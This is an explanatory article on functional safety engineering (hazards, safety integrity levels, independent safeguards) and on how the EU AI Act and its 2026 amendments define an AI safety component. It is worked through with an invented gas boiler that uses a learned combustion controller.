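# Where to draw the line between an AI product and an AI safety component

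## Hazards, safety functions and integrity levels

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with equipment that is safe only while some active device does its job, such as a valve that closes in time or a sensor that stops a motor. Manufacturers now build AI into much of this equipment, including cars, factory robots, aircraft and medical devices. Some of these AI systems must pass an independent assessment and meet strict reliability targets before they go on sale, while others ship as ordinary features. The difference depends on two tests. The legal test is whether a statute treats the system as a safety component, meaning a part that performs a safety function or, under the European Union's AI Act, a part whose failure endangers people or property. The engineering test is the integrity level of the function the system performs, a grade that sets how rarely the function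 may fail and how strictly its makers must develop it. The two tests developed separately and can give different answers for the same part.

Take a gas boiler that heats a house. A fan supplies air, a valve supplies gas, and a controller adjusts both many times a minute. In this boiler the controller is a learned component: its behaviour comes from training on data, here thousands of hours of combustion records, instead of from rules that a programmer wrote by hand. It tunes the flame to save fuel. Beside it is a much simpler device, a flame guard, with a sensor and a shut-off valve of its own. When the flame goes out, the guard cuts the gas. Which of these parts must somebody prove safe? (The boiler is invented, and all its numbers below are illustrative.)

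### How a boiler becomes dangerous

The vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the general standard on functional safety, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first issued in 1998 and last revised in 2010. *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (Fowler, 2022) sets out its definitions. A hazard is a potential source of harm. The most obvious one in the boiler is unburnt gas, which builds up if the flame dies while the valve stays open. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A safe state is a condition of the equipment in which the danger is under control. For the boiler, that is a closed gas valve, which at worst leaves the house cold. A safety function is meant to reach or hold the safe state when one particular dangerous event occurs. Cutting the gas within a few seconds of losing the flame is therefore a safety function, but keeping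 the water at 60 degrees on as little gas as possible is not, because it isn't meant to reach or hold the safe state.

Many machines cannot reach a safe state as easily as the boiler can; an aircraft in flight cannot just switch off. Quéré and Baufreton (2017), in *Normes pour la Sûreté de fonctionnement*, presented the work of a group of safety engineers from aviation, cars, rail, nuclear power and other industries. They observed that designers may separate the safety system from the control system when the machine has a safe state to go to, as the boiler does.

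The flame can go out for different reasons. A random fault is a physical failure, such as a relay contact welding shut or a wire corroding. Nobody can predict when one will occur, but they occur at a fairly steady rate across many units. A systematic fault is a mistake in the design. If a programmer enters the wrong timing for the gas valve, every boiler from that production line has the same flaw, and only a design change removes it. A performance insufficiency can put out the flame without any fault. The learned controller may receive a gas blend that was rare in its training data, set a mixture too thin to burn, and blow out the flame, even though the wiring is sound and the code is what its authors intended.

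Engineers took up these problems roughly in that order. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of a technical report by the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), says the field concentrated on random hardware failures until safety functions began to use software, and then on design mistakes. Standards for performance insufficiency came later still. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) deals with malfunctions by extending ISO 26262, the car industry's main functional safety standard, and with insufficiencies by extending a newer one, ISO 21448. One of its examples, an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise performance, resembles the boiler. *Road vehicles* applies to this unit, but ISO 21448, which covers functions that need an accurate picture of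 their surroundings, does not.

The flame guard is an independent safeguard, a separate device that keeps the equipment safe even if the main controller fails. Welded relays, programming errors and unusual gas blends can all lead to a missing flame, and the guard measures only whether the flame is present. This makes it well suited to use alongside a learned component, because nobody can list in advance every input on which such a component will go wrong.

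### How engineers set the level

Engineers first list what the boiler and its ordinary controller could do to people without safeguards, estimate how often each event would happen, and choose a rate they will tolerate. The estimated rate divided by the tolerable rate is the risk reduction that safety functions must provide. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, gives the example of a tank whose pressure exceeds the design limit about once in 5 years. If the owner will tolerate this once in 10,000 years, protection must cut the frequency by a factor of 2,000. A single safety function that provides all of this reduction may fail on at most 5 demands in 10,000. Alternatively, the designer can use a function that fails once in 100 demands and back it up with another device that fails 5 times in 100, since the product of the two failure rates is the same.

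Choosing a tolerable rate is uncomfortable because any rate above zero implies that some harm is acceptable. Lundteigen cites the offshore oil and gas industry, which often accepts the loss of a main safety function, such as a platform's escape routes or main supports, no more than once in 10,000 years. The limit for any single event that could cause such a loss is typically ten times stricter. British practice adds a middle zone in which the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

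IEC 61508 sorts the results into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 1 the lowest. For a function that has to act less than once a year on average, the level depends on the average probability that it fails when needed. For a function that acts more often, or runs continuously as part of normal operation, it depends on the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The bands below combine that hourly scale with the on-demand figures in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024).

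| SIL | Failures on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour, frequent or continuous use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour is one dangerous failure in ten million hours, or about 1,100 years of continuous running.

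According to Lundteigen, the probability calculations leave out some kinds of failure and rest on uncertain data, so the level also determines how much care developers must take over hardware layout, software, tools and procedures. For example, the standard highly recommends a strongly typed programming language at every level, but highly recommends automated checking of error-prone language features only at SIL 3 and SIL 4.

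A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a safety function. Fowler quotes a note in the standard according to which a SIL "is not a property of a system, subsystem, element or component"; a "SIL 3 controller" means a controller that can support functions up to SIL 3. IEC's (2004) basic guide to the standard gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When somebody lifts the cover by 5 millimetres, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within a second, at SIL 2. That level covers the switch, circuit, motor and brake together. So we can't say what SIL a neural network needs without knowing the safety function, the machine around it and the other protection in place.

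### PL, ASIL and DAL

Other industries have their own scales. Machine builders can use performance levels (PL), from a to e. Carmakers use automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), from A to D, and classify functions that need no special safety measures as QM ("quality management"). Aviation uses development assurance levels (DAL), which run the other way, from E for functions with no safety effect up to A. The table follows a comparison in *Rationale*, a technical note from the chipmaker Microchip, which matches the scales by dangerous failures per hour.

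| Dangerous failures per hour | SIL | PL | ASIL | DAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | below SIL 1 | a | – | D, E |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | b, c | – | C |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | d | – | C |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | e | B, C | B |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 4 | – | D | B |
| below 10⁻⁹ | – | – | – | A |

The failure rates in this table are comparable, but the table isn't suitable for converting a certificate from one scale into another, because the industries reach their grades by different routes and attach different duties to them. Carmakers combine the severity of the harm, the share of driving time in which it could happen, and the driver's chance of controlling the situation, rather than starting from a failure rate. Quéré and Baufreton give the example of a car that loses its headlights, where the grade depends on how often people drive at night on unlit roads and on whether the driver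 can still stop somewhere safe. In aviation the severity of the worst consequence sets the grade.

The SIL closest to ASIL D depends on what is compared. By failure rate it is SIL 4, but engineers who compare the required fault detection usually choose SIL 3, partly because SIL 4 calls for redundant hardware and ASIL D does not. ASIL A has no failure-rate target, so it is not in the table. The Association for Advancing Automation's *When Automotive Safety Meets Machinery Safety* concludes that ASIL D has no one-to-one equivalent in SIL 3 or PL e, and advises suppliers to expect a formal gap analysis when they move a part between industries. Quéré and Baufreton left open whether the top grades of aviation, industry and cars give the same confidence. Redmill complains in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* that the standards derive their SILs differently and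 that none explains the idea satisfactorily.

Household appliances have another scheme. *Comparative Overview of Safety Standards Across Domains* (2024), from the testing and certification body SIQ, describes the classes in the appliance standard IEC 60730 as simpler, with more weight on self-checks during operation than on probabilities. The maker of a real domestic boiler would encounter those classes first. This section uses SILs because they show the reasoning more clearly.

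### The boiler in numbers

Suppose the learned controller fails dangerously 0.1 times a year, so that once in ten years it lets the flame die with the gas still flowing. Suppose too that the tolerable rate of gas build-up is 2 in 10,000 per boiler per year. (Across a million boilers that is 200 events a year, which a regulator might well find too many. The method is the same for a stricter figure.) The flame guard then has to catch almost all of the controller's failures:

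0.0002 per year ÷ 0.1 per year = 0.002

The guard may fail on at most 2 demands in 1,000. This is a risk reduction factor of 500, which falls in the SIL 2 band, so the guard's makers must follow the SIL 2 rules for design and development. The learned controller needs no integrity level. Its maker can retrain or replace it, provided the figure of 0.1 a year remains true.

Whether a guard achieves its target of 2 in 1,000 depends partly on how often it is tested. A fault in an idle device stays hidden until somebody tests it, so the average probability of failure on demand is roughly the rate of hidden faults multiplied by half the time between tests. A guard that develops such a fault once in 250 years and is tested every year has an average probability of 0.004 × ½ = 0.002. If the household skips every other annual test, the probability doubles to 0.004, which misses the target although it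 is still within the SIL 2 band.

Now take the guard away. Every dangerous failure of the controller reaches the household, so the controller itself must meet the tolerable rate. It works continuously, so the hourly scale applies:

0.0002 per year ÷ 8,760 hours per year ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

That is about 2.3 dangerous failures in 100 million hours, which is SIL 3 and 500 times lower than the controller's actual rate. Even if the controller were that good, it would be hard to demonstrate. Thirty boilers that run for a year without a dangerous failure support a claim of at most 0.1 dangerous failures a year per boiler, with 95 percent confidence. Supporting a claim of 2 in 10,000 a year at the same confidence would take about 15,000 failure-free boiler-years.

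The development rules are a further obstacle. According to Lundteigen, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI in safety functions. She thinks the difficulty is that learned components lack properties expected of safety software under the standard. They have training data in place of an explicit specification, reviewers cannot check their code as they would ordinary code, and their behaviour can surprise people when conditions change. The 2024 technical report leaves a little more room for AI. One of its classes is for AI that existing standards cannot fully cover but extra verification and testing can make acceptable. Another is for AI for which no known methods reduce the risk enough. According to the report, deep-learning models are expected to fall into one of these two classes.

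The exclusion may not last. Lundteigen recalls that when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many safety engineers wanted to keep their hardwired relays because they saw software as less transparent, harder to verify and prone to faults that stay hidden for years. IEC 61508 came out of the effort to answer these objections. ISO and the IEC are now turning the 2024 report into a formal standard. For now, though, a boiler maker has an established route to market with a flame guard and hardly any without one.

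### The ceiling on an ungraded controller

We have so far assumed that the controller fails dangerously 0.1 times a year. A manufacturer has a motive to claim a lower rate, because at 0.01 times a year the guard could fail on 2 demands in 100, and a cheaper SIL 1 guard would be enough.

IEC 61508 limits how low a failure rate can be claimed for an ungraded controller. Under a clause that Fowler quotes, a control system counts as safety-related if anyone claims that its control function fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, and it must then meet all the standard's requirements for the SIL that matches the claim. That threshold is 0.088 failures a year. The boiler controller's rate of 0.1 a year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, just above the threshold, so the clause doesn't apply to it. A claim of 0.01 a year would make the whole controller, including its learned component, a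 SIL 1 system. Even at the threshold, the guard would need a probability of failure on demand of about 0.0023 (0.0002 ÷ 0.088), so no permissible claim for an ungraded controller can bring this boiler's guard down to SIL 1.

The process industry applies the same limit when it calculates risk. Lundteigen describes layers of protection analysis, a method in which engineers multiply the frequency of an initiating event by the failure probability of each barrier. They may credit an ordinary control system with at most a tenfold risk reduction, and with none for events that the system itself causes.

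Leaving a controller without an integrity level also takes work. Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To...*, a support article from the control equipment maker, reproduces the IEC's summary of the conditions. The designer must assume a failure rate above 10⁻⁵ per hour, show that the controller achieves that rate, determine all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes, and keep it separate from and independent of every safety-related system.

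The designer can draw up the required list of failure modes for the boiler's neural network from its outputs. The controller sets a fan speed and a valve opening, and the dangerous combinations of the two are the same however the network computes them. The list could not be this short for a controller with hundreds of possible actions.

The technical report from the Bureau of Indian Standards would not exempt the boiler's controller either. It has a usage level for AI that lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, such as AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. The boiler's controller fits this level because the guard exists to catch its failures. For this level, the report calls for a suitable set of requirements and allows training only during development, so a controller that kept learning in people's homes would not qualify. The restriction is reasonable,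 because an update that raised the controller's dangerous failures from 0.1 to 1 a year would raise gas build-up to 2 in 1,000 a year, ten times the tolerable rate, even with the guard performing exactly as specified.

### When the guard is not independent

Multiplying 0.1 by 0.002 is valid only if the guard's failures are independent of the controller's. Designers are tempted to break this condition by having both use the same sensor, because one sensor is cheaper than two. For example, the electrode that detects a flame also produces a signal that varies with the mixture of gas and air, and a fuel-saving controller needs that signal.

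Suppose the controller and the guard share that sensor, and that one in ten of the controller's dangerous failures begins with a false reading that shows a healthy flame where there is none. Those 0.01 failures a year pass straight through, because the guard has the same false reading. The guard still deals with the rest:

0.01 + (0.09 × 0.002) ≈ 0.0102 per year

That is about fifty times the tolerable rate. The guard may still hold its SIL 2 certificate, and each of its parts may be as reliable as before. Improving the guard hardly helps, because even a perfect one would only reduce the total to 0.01. To meet the target, the designer would have to reduce shared failures to less than 1 in 500 of the controller's total, or pay for the second sensor.

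A shared processor raises a similar problem. If one computer runs several safety functions without sufficient independence between them, the IEC's guide applies the strictest level to the entire system. By the same logic, if the guard software ran on the controller's chip, the learned component would also have to meet SIL 2, unless the designer could show that it cannot disturb the guard. The 2024 technical report mentions software partitions, such as a sandbox or a hypervisor, as ways to prevent such interference.

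A guard can also be independent and reliable and still not protect against a hazard. Fowler argues that safety assessments in transport often concentrate on how rarely a safety function fails and neglect how much risk it could remove if it never failed. For example, the boiler's second hazard is carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas produced when the fuel burns with too little air. The flame guard doesn't react because the flame is still present, and the learned controller sets the air supply.

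IEC 61508 calls for a safety function for each hazardous event, so the designer has to repeat the analysis for carbon monoxide. The designer might fit a sensor in the flue with its own shut-off, or a mechanical stop that prevents the valve and fan from producing a dangerous mixture. Without such a measure, the controller alone has to meet the tolerable rate for poisoning, so it needs a SIL even if the flame guard is good. A learned component can therefore go without a SIL only if the analysis justifies this for each hazard.

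### What a law adds

The calculation determines how good the guard must be, but not who has to check the result or whether the boiler may be sold. In the European Union, legislation sets general requirements and the European Commission lists the standards that give the detail, as Lundteigen's *Machinery Safety* explains for machines.

Legal analysis begins with the intended purpose, which is the use that the provider states in the instructions, documentation and sales material. If one company sells the boiler's controller as a way to save gas and another sells identical software as protection against gas leaks, the law can treat the two products differently. The next step is conformity assessment, the check before sale that the product meets the legal requirements. The manufacturer may do this alone for many products, but for others the law requires a notified body, an independent organisation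 that a national authority has designated. Testing companies such as TÜV also issue SIL certificates, which attest conformity with IEC 61508 but do not by themselves satisfy a statute.

The engineer assigned SIL 2 to the boiler's guard and no level to its controller. The controller's legal status depends on how the AI Act defines a safety component, so the engineer's result does not decide it.

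## The European Union's definition and its 2026 rewrite

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems. Under Article 6(1), the boiler's controller would be high-risk if it met two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or be such a product itself. That product must also require a third-party conformity assessment before sale.

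Annex I is a closed list of laws governing machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment, gas appliances, medical devices, cars, aircraft and several other kinds of goods, for both home and professional use. Being inside such a product does not by itself make an AI system high-risk.

The Act applies only to AI systems, meaning machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The flame guard, which the engineer graded SIL 2, is almost certainly not an AI system because it compares one signal with a fixed threshold. The legal question is therefore about the controller, which has no integrity level.

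### Two ways to be a safety component

Article 3(14) defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function for the product, or whose failure or malfunctioning endangers people's health and safety, or property. Engineers will find the second test unfamiliar. Under IEC 61508, a controller with no safety function can stay outside the standard, provided nobody claims too low a failure rate for it, but the same controller can be a safety component under Article 3(14) if its failure endangers people or property.

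The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include an example very close to our boiler, in which an AI system tunes the combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy. Saving energy is not a safety function, so the system fails the purpose test. But if the appliance is designed in a way that lets a failure of the system release carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire, the system passes the consequence test and is a safety component. An AI system that only plans heating times around the household's habits passes neither test, because the worst it can do is leave people cold or raise their bills.

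The condition about the appliance's design matters for a boiler with an independent safeguard. The European Commission adds that a failure must be more than a theoretical possibility and must create danger in the context of the product. A manufacturer could therefore argue that losing the flame is harmless in a boiler with a flame guard. This argument is reasonable for unburnt gas but fails for carbon monoxide, which the guard does not detect. Even for unburnt gas, the Commission gives no figure below which a failure becomes theoretical, whereas the engineer had a tolerable rate to judge the guard by. A manufacturer and a market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on sale) could therefore look at the same calculation and disagree.

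The draft also gives "failure" a broad meaning. It includes missed detections, false alarms, late outputs, loss of service and performance that drifts over time. The cause may be a programming error or an unforeseen input. The engineers' distinction between malfunctions and performance insufficiencies makes no difference here. A controller that blows out the flame on a rare gas blend has failed, even if every part works as built. Danger includes psychological trauma but not lost money, a damaged reputation or inconvenience.

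Providers have much more influence over the purpose test than over the consequence test, because they write the intended purpose themselves, while the evidence for the consequence test is the system's architecture and an analysis of how it can fail. The European Commission limits this influence. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. Forbidding a use in the terms of service does not help a provider whose advertising promotes it. The Commission applies the same approach to general-purpose AI systems. A company that later gives a system a high-risk purpose may take on the provider's duties.

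### Why legislators reopened the definition

The 2024 version of Article 3(14) used the term "safety function" without defining it. Legislators might have left this alone if the Act's timetable had held. The Act presumes that a high-risk system complies if it follows harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has listed for the purpose. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission ordered these standards in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies concerned. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Many member states were also late in setting up their authorities.

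In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, which Parliament approved on 16 June and the Council of national governments approved on 29 June. The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules were due to apply.

The new definition was part of this package, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies it in recital 7, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the law's articles. According to the recital, the old definition was too unclear for providers to tell whether they had a safety component, so it risked making more systems high-risk than the Act's risk-based approach could justify.

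The recital does not name the providers who had this trouble. Some of the pressure for lighter rules came from the machinery industry. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), written for the European Trade Union Confederation, describes sustained lobbying by parts of that industry for simpler compliance in the name of European competitiveness. The same package moved machinery out of the Act's directly applicable rules, officially to avoid duplication with machinery law.

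The unions reply that the Act already had ways to avoid duplication, which is correct. Manufacturers may include the assessment of AI risks in the risk and quality management that product law already requires, and recital 37 of the Omnibus lists the provisions that allow this. It is harder to know whether these provisions would have saved manufacturers much work, since the high-risk rules had not yet applied to anyone.

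Ståhl and Romani also warn that any further narrowing of "safety component" could put AI-supported braking outside the high-risk class. They imagine a forklift truck with an AI system that brakes for people. A colleague steps out from behind boxes, the system does not recognise them as a person, and the driver has to brake. Nobody can establish afterwards whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault, because no record exists. Under the July 2026 wording this system is still a safety component, because its purpose is to prevent collisions.

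### The July 2026 wording

The new Article 3(14) keeps both tests and defines the purpose test. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the official text, shows three new paragraphs in Article 6.

- Article 6(1a) is an exclusion. AI systems are not safety components if their only use is for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
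- Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion. An AI system is a safety component, whatever Article 6(1a) provides, if its failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety.
- Article 6(1c) deals with products that need a third-party assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as their use of radio spectrum. These products do not meet the assessment condition in Article 6(1).

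The table compares the old and new results for a component of a listed product.

| What the provider intends | What failure endangers | Safety component under the 2024 text? | Safety component since July 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preventing or reducing a danger | Anything | Yes | Yes |
| Something else | People | Yes | Yes, under Article 6(1b) |
| Something else | Only property | Yes | Unclear |
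| Something else | Nothing | No | No, under Article 6(1a) |

Only one row changes, because the exclusion in Article 6(1a) is circular. A provider who wants to know whether a system is a safety component must first know whether it handles only non-safety aspects, and the Act doesn't define those separately. The list of activities doesn't help much, because the paragraph excludes only the non-safety part of each one. Tuning a flame, for example, is performance optimisation, but whether it is a non-safety aspect of performance depends on what harm a badly tuned flame can do to the household. This is the consequence test again, which Article 6(1b) states explicitly.

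The exclusion still has some use. The maker of a toy that recommends music can now cite a specific provision, and an authority that wants to treat the recommender as a safety component has to identify a dangerous failure. Because the exclusion is restricted to systems "solely" used for non-safety aspects, a camera system that counts parcels on a conveyor belt may benefit from Article 6(1a), but one that also stops the belt when it sees a hand may not.

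Recital 7 contains a similar list, but there "non-safety related" qualifies only quality control, so user assistance and automation appear to fall outside safety functions. In Article 6(1a) the phrase qualifies every item. The recital's wording would favour a company that sells emergency braking as "driver assistance", but the company should not rely on it. EU courts use recitals to interpret articles, not to contradict them, and a braking system that fails to detect a pedestrian would come under Article 6(1b) anyway.

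### Does the missing word "property" matter?

Article 3(14) refers to danger to "persons or property" in both of its tests, while Article 6(1b) refers only to "health and safety". Suppose a second learned component runs the boiler's water pump to save electricity. Its worst failure is to leave the pump off on a freezing night while the family is away, so that the pipes burst and flood the house. This endangers property but no people.

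Under Article 3(14) alone, the pump controller is a safety component. Under Article 6(1a) it may not be one, because saving electricity is performance optimisation, and Article 6(1b) does not clearly restore that status. A provider who wants the lighter treatment can point out that the legislators wrote "property" twice in one provision and left it out of the other.

There are two good replies. Article 3(14) treats danger to property as a safety matter, so arguably a system that can flood a house isn't limited to "non-safety related aspects" and Article 6(1a) never applies to it. Recital 7 also directs the concept of a safety component at systems that could harm persons or property. These replies seem stronger than the argument from the omission, but no court has ruled on the point, and a provider who relies on the omission is taking a risk. The practical stakes are probably small, because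 most failures that destroy property, such as fires and explosions, also endanger people.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

The European Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, twelve days after the political deal and ten weeks before the new wording took effect. They had been due in February (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but market surveillance authorities are likely to use them as a starting point. The consultation closed on 23 July. Secure Privacy (2026), a vendor of compliance software, reports that the Commission intends to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have done so by early December.

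The draft quotes the old Article 3(14), but most of its reasoning still applies after the change. Its explanation of a safety function is nearly identical to the definition the legislators adopted. It already excludes optimisation and convenience from safety functions, but still applies the consequence test to systems that serve those purposes.

According to the European Commission, the definition in the AI Act is autonomous, meaning that definitions of "safety component" in other EU laws do not affect it. A part can therefore be a safety component under lift or machinery law but not under the AI Act, or the reverse. The definition is also independent of engineering standards, so a safety component can have any safety integrity level (SIL) or none, although the Commission does not discuss these levels.

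An AI system can be a safety component even if the provider supplies it as an add-on, a software update or a remote service. A boiler maker therefore cannot avoid the high-risk class by running the combustion controller in a data centre, or by selling the boiler without the controller and installing it over the internet a year later.

Three of the draft's examples are AI systems that have a harmless purpose but can be dangerous when they fail. An AI system in a lift times the doors and detects obstacles. Its provider may want only efficient operation, but a malfunction could injure somebody in the doorway. A lane assistance system may be meant to make driving more pleasant, but it can steer unexpectedly and cause a collision. An AI system on a farm chooses which areas to spray, to save chemicals, but it can endanger people nearby. Under the new wording, all three could be considered for the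 Article 6(1a) exclusion for efficiency, convenience or optimisation, but they remain safety components under Article 6(1b).

The sprayer example stretches the idea of failure further than the lift and car examples do. The lift's obstacle detector fails when it misses an obstacle it was designed to detect. The sprayer may pick exactly the areas its designers wanted and still be dangerous, because nobody designed it to take account of people. The European Commission nevertheless uses it as an example of danger from failure or malfunctioning. On that reading, a provider has to examine what the system leaves out as well as what it gets wrong, which is closer to a full hazard analysis of the machine than to a software test. A provider could reasonably object that a system can't fail at a task it was not designed to do. Article 6(1b) does not resolve the question, because it uses the same words,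 "failure or malfunctioning".

The thermostat is the draft's main example of AI that is not a safety component. It learns the household's routines and adjusts the temperature, and the worst result of a failure is discomfort or a higher bill, so it passes neither test. Most AI in washing machines, refrigerators, air purifiers and televisions is outside the definition for the same reason. But the Commission adds in a footnote that thermostats, smart door locks and child locks can qualify, depending on their design and foreseeable use, particularly around children or vulnerable people. A thermostat that turns down the heating in January could endanger a frail 90-year-old, even though it would only be a nuisance in most homes. If the manufacturer can foresee that customer, the consequence test becomes relevant.

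Borak (2026) reports in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups complain the draft leaves legal uncertainties and could classify too many systems, including general-purpose AI, as high-risk. The most detailed criticism concerns the assessment condition.

### When manufacturers may check their own products

EU product laws share a set of conformity assessment procedures, called modules and lettered A to H. Under module A, the manufacturer alone checks the product. Almost all the others involve a notified body or, for some checks on production, an accredited in-house body. Some laws always require a notified body. Under the gas appliances regulation, for example, a notified body has to examine the design of every boiler model before it goes on sale. Since the combustion controller is also a safety component, it is a high-risk AI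 system.

Other laws require a notified body for some products unless the manufacturer follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, in which case module A is enough. This applies to toys, some machinery and some aspects of radio equipment. A manufacturer might expect that following the standards takes its product out of the high-risk class, since the product then needs no third-party assessment.

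In the European Commission's view, the choice of conformity assessment procedure does not change a product's class. The class depends on whether the law subjects the product to "enhanced regulatory scrutiny", which can consist of self-assessment with mandatory standards. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a commentary by an international law firm, considers this interpretation much broader than a plain reading of the Act. Many businesses had assumed that a product on the module A route could not contain a high-risk AI system, and the firm advises them to look again.

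The textual objection to the Commission's reading is strong. Article 6(1) refers to products that must undergo a third-party assessment, and a product that can lawfully go on sale without one does not fit that wording well. But without the Commission's reading, a manufacturer could choose its own risk class by choosing how to show compliance, and two identical toys could end up in different classes. A recital in the EU's toy safety regulation also explicitly adopts the Commission's reading.

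The Omnibus has since strengthened the Commission's position. In recital 20, the European Parliament and Council explain that manufacturers keep any option to rely on harmonised standards even when a product contains a high-risk AI system. That makes sense only if a self-assessed product can contain such a system. So although a high-risk system must always meet the Act's requirements, a notified body does not always check that it does.

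Article 6(1c) also narrows the assessment condition, by excluding assessments that concern only radio spectrum, or interference that does not affect health and safety. Radio equipment law lets manufacturers assess ordinary product safety themselves, with or without harmonised standards, but may require a notified body for the radio side. Without the new paragraph, a Wi-Fi thermostat with a safety function might have become high-risk because its radio needed a notified body's assessment. Now a thermostat sold to protect frail people from the cold could have a safety function and still not be high-risk, if radio equipment law is the only listed law that covers it.

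The European Commission's draft guidelines had a similar but narrower exclusion, covering only public interests other than health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 6(1c) refers only to health and safety. So if a product needs a notified body solely to protect its users' personal data, the draft would count that assessment, but the new law apparently does not. The final guidelines will have to follow the law on this point.

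### Sections A and B, and the dates

The duties for high-risk systems can differ greatly because Annex I has two parts. Section A lists laws that follow the EU's common model for product legislation, including those on toys, lifts, gas appliances, radio equipment and medical devices. The Act's own requirements apply directly to high-risk systems in these products. They cover areas such as risk management, training data, technical documentation, human oversight and cybersecurity, and become part of the product's ordinary conformity assessment.

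Section B lists the laws on cars, farm vehicles, aircraft, marine equipment and railways, to which the Omnibus added machinery. For products covered by these laws, only Article 6(1), a new Article 60a on testing in real-world conditions and Articles 102 to 112 of the Act apply from the start, under the amended Article 2(2) in the Future of Life Institute's edition. Manufacturers will face the detailed requirements when the EU writes equivalent ones into each sector's rules, which it is to do "in due course" under recital 27 of the Omnibus.

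The draft's examples fall in both sections. The boiler's combustion controller and the lift's door system are in Section A, so their providers must meet the Act's requirements directly. Lane assistance is in Section B. It is also a safety component, and it is high-risk if it meets the assessment condition, but its provider's duties come from vehicle law. The crop sprayer is in Section B whether the law treats it as a machine or as a farm vehicle. Section B also covers several of the draft's clearest examples of a safety function, including a camera system that stops a robot when somebody enters its cell and a train system that monitors speed limits to prevent derailments.

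The direct duties may shrink even under Section A. Article 2(13), also new, allows the Commission to limit specific requirements of the Act where a product law already gives equal or better protection, provided the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

The requirements for high-risk systems under Article 6(1) apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than the 2024 text provided. According to recital 39 of the European Parliament and Council's text, a manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the cut-off date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it makes a significant change to the design. The recital does not settle whether retraining a learned component is such a change, which matters to a boiler maker who updates the combustion controller every winter.

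According to the European Parliament's briefing, by October 2026 CEN and CENELEC had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, and the rest were in development. This directly affects self-assessment, because manufacturers cannot follow unfinished standards.

### Safety components in critical infrastructure

An AI system can also be a high-risk safety component without belonging to any product in Annex I. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI, most of them unrelated to equipment, such as recruitment and credit scoring. One entry covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This entry has no assessment condition, and its requirements apply from 2 December 2027, eight months before those for products.

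*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that the Commission's draft applies this entry only when the organisation using the system is a "critical entity". National governments confer that status under a separate directive on the resilience of essential services. The same software can therefore be high-risk at one water company and not at another. An operator does not have to tell its supplier that it has this status; it can instead require high-risk compliance in its procurement documents.

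The Commission also reads "safety component" more narrowly for infrastructure than for products. The system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. A system that watches traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, but one that only gives staff an analysis of traffic flow is not. Fire alarm controllers in cloud computing centres and systems that recognise heavy loads on weak bridges are also high-risk. Software that forecasts electricity demand is not high-risk if other systems handle the core safety functions. The Annex III exemption for systems that pose no significant risk will rarely apply here, because it is meant for minor supporting tasks, and directly protecting infrastructure goes beyond those.

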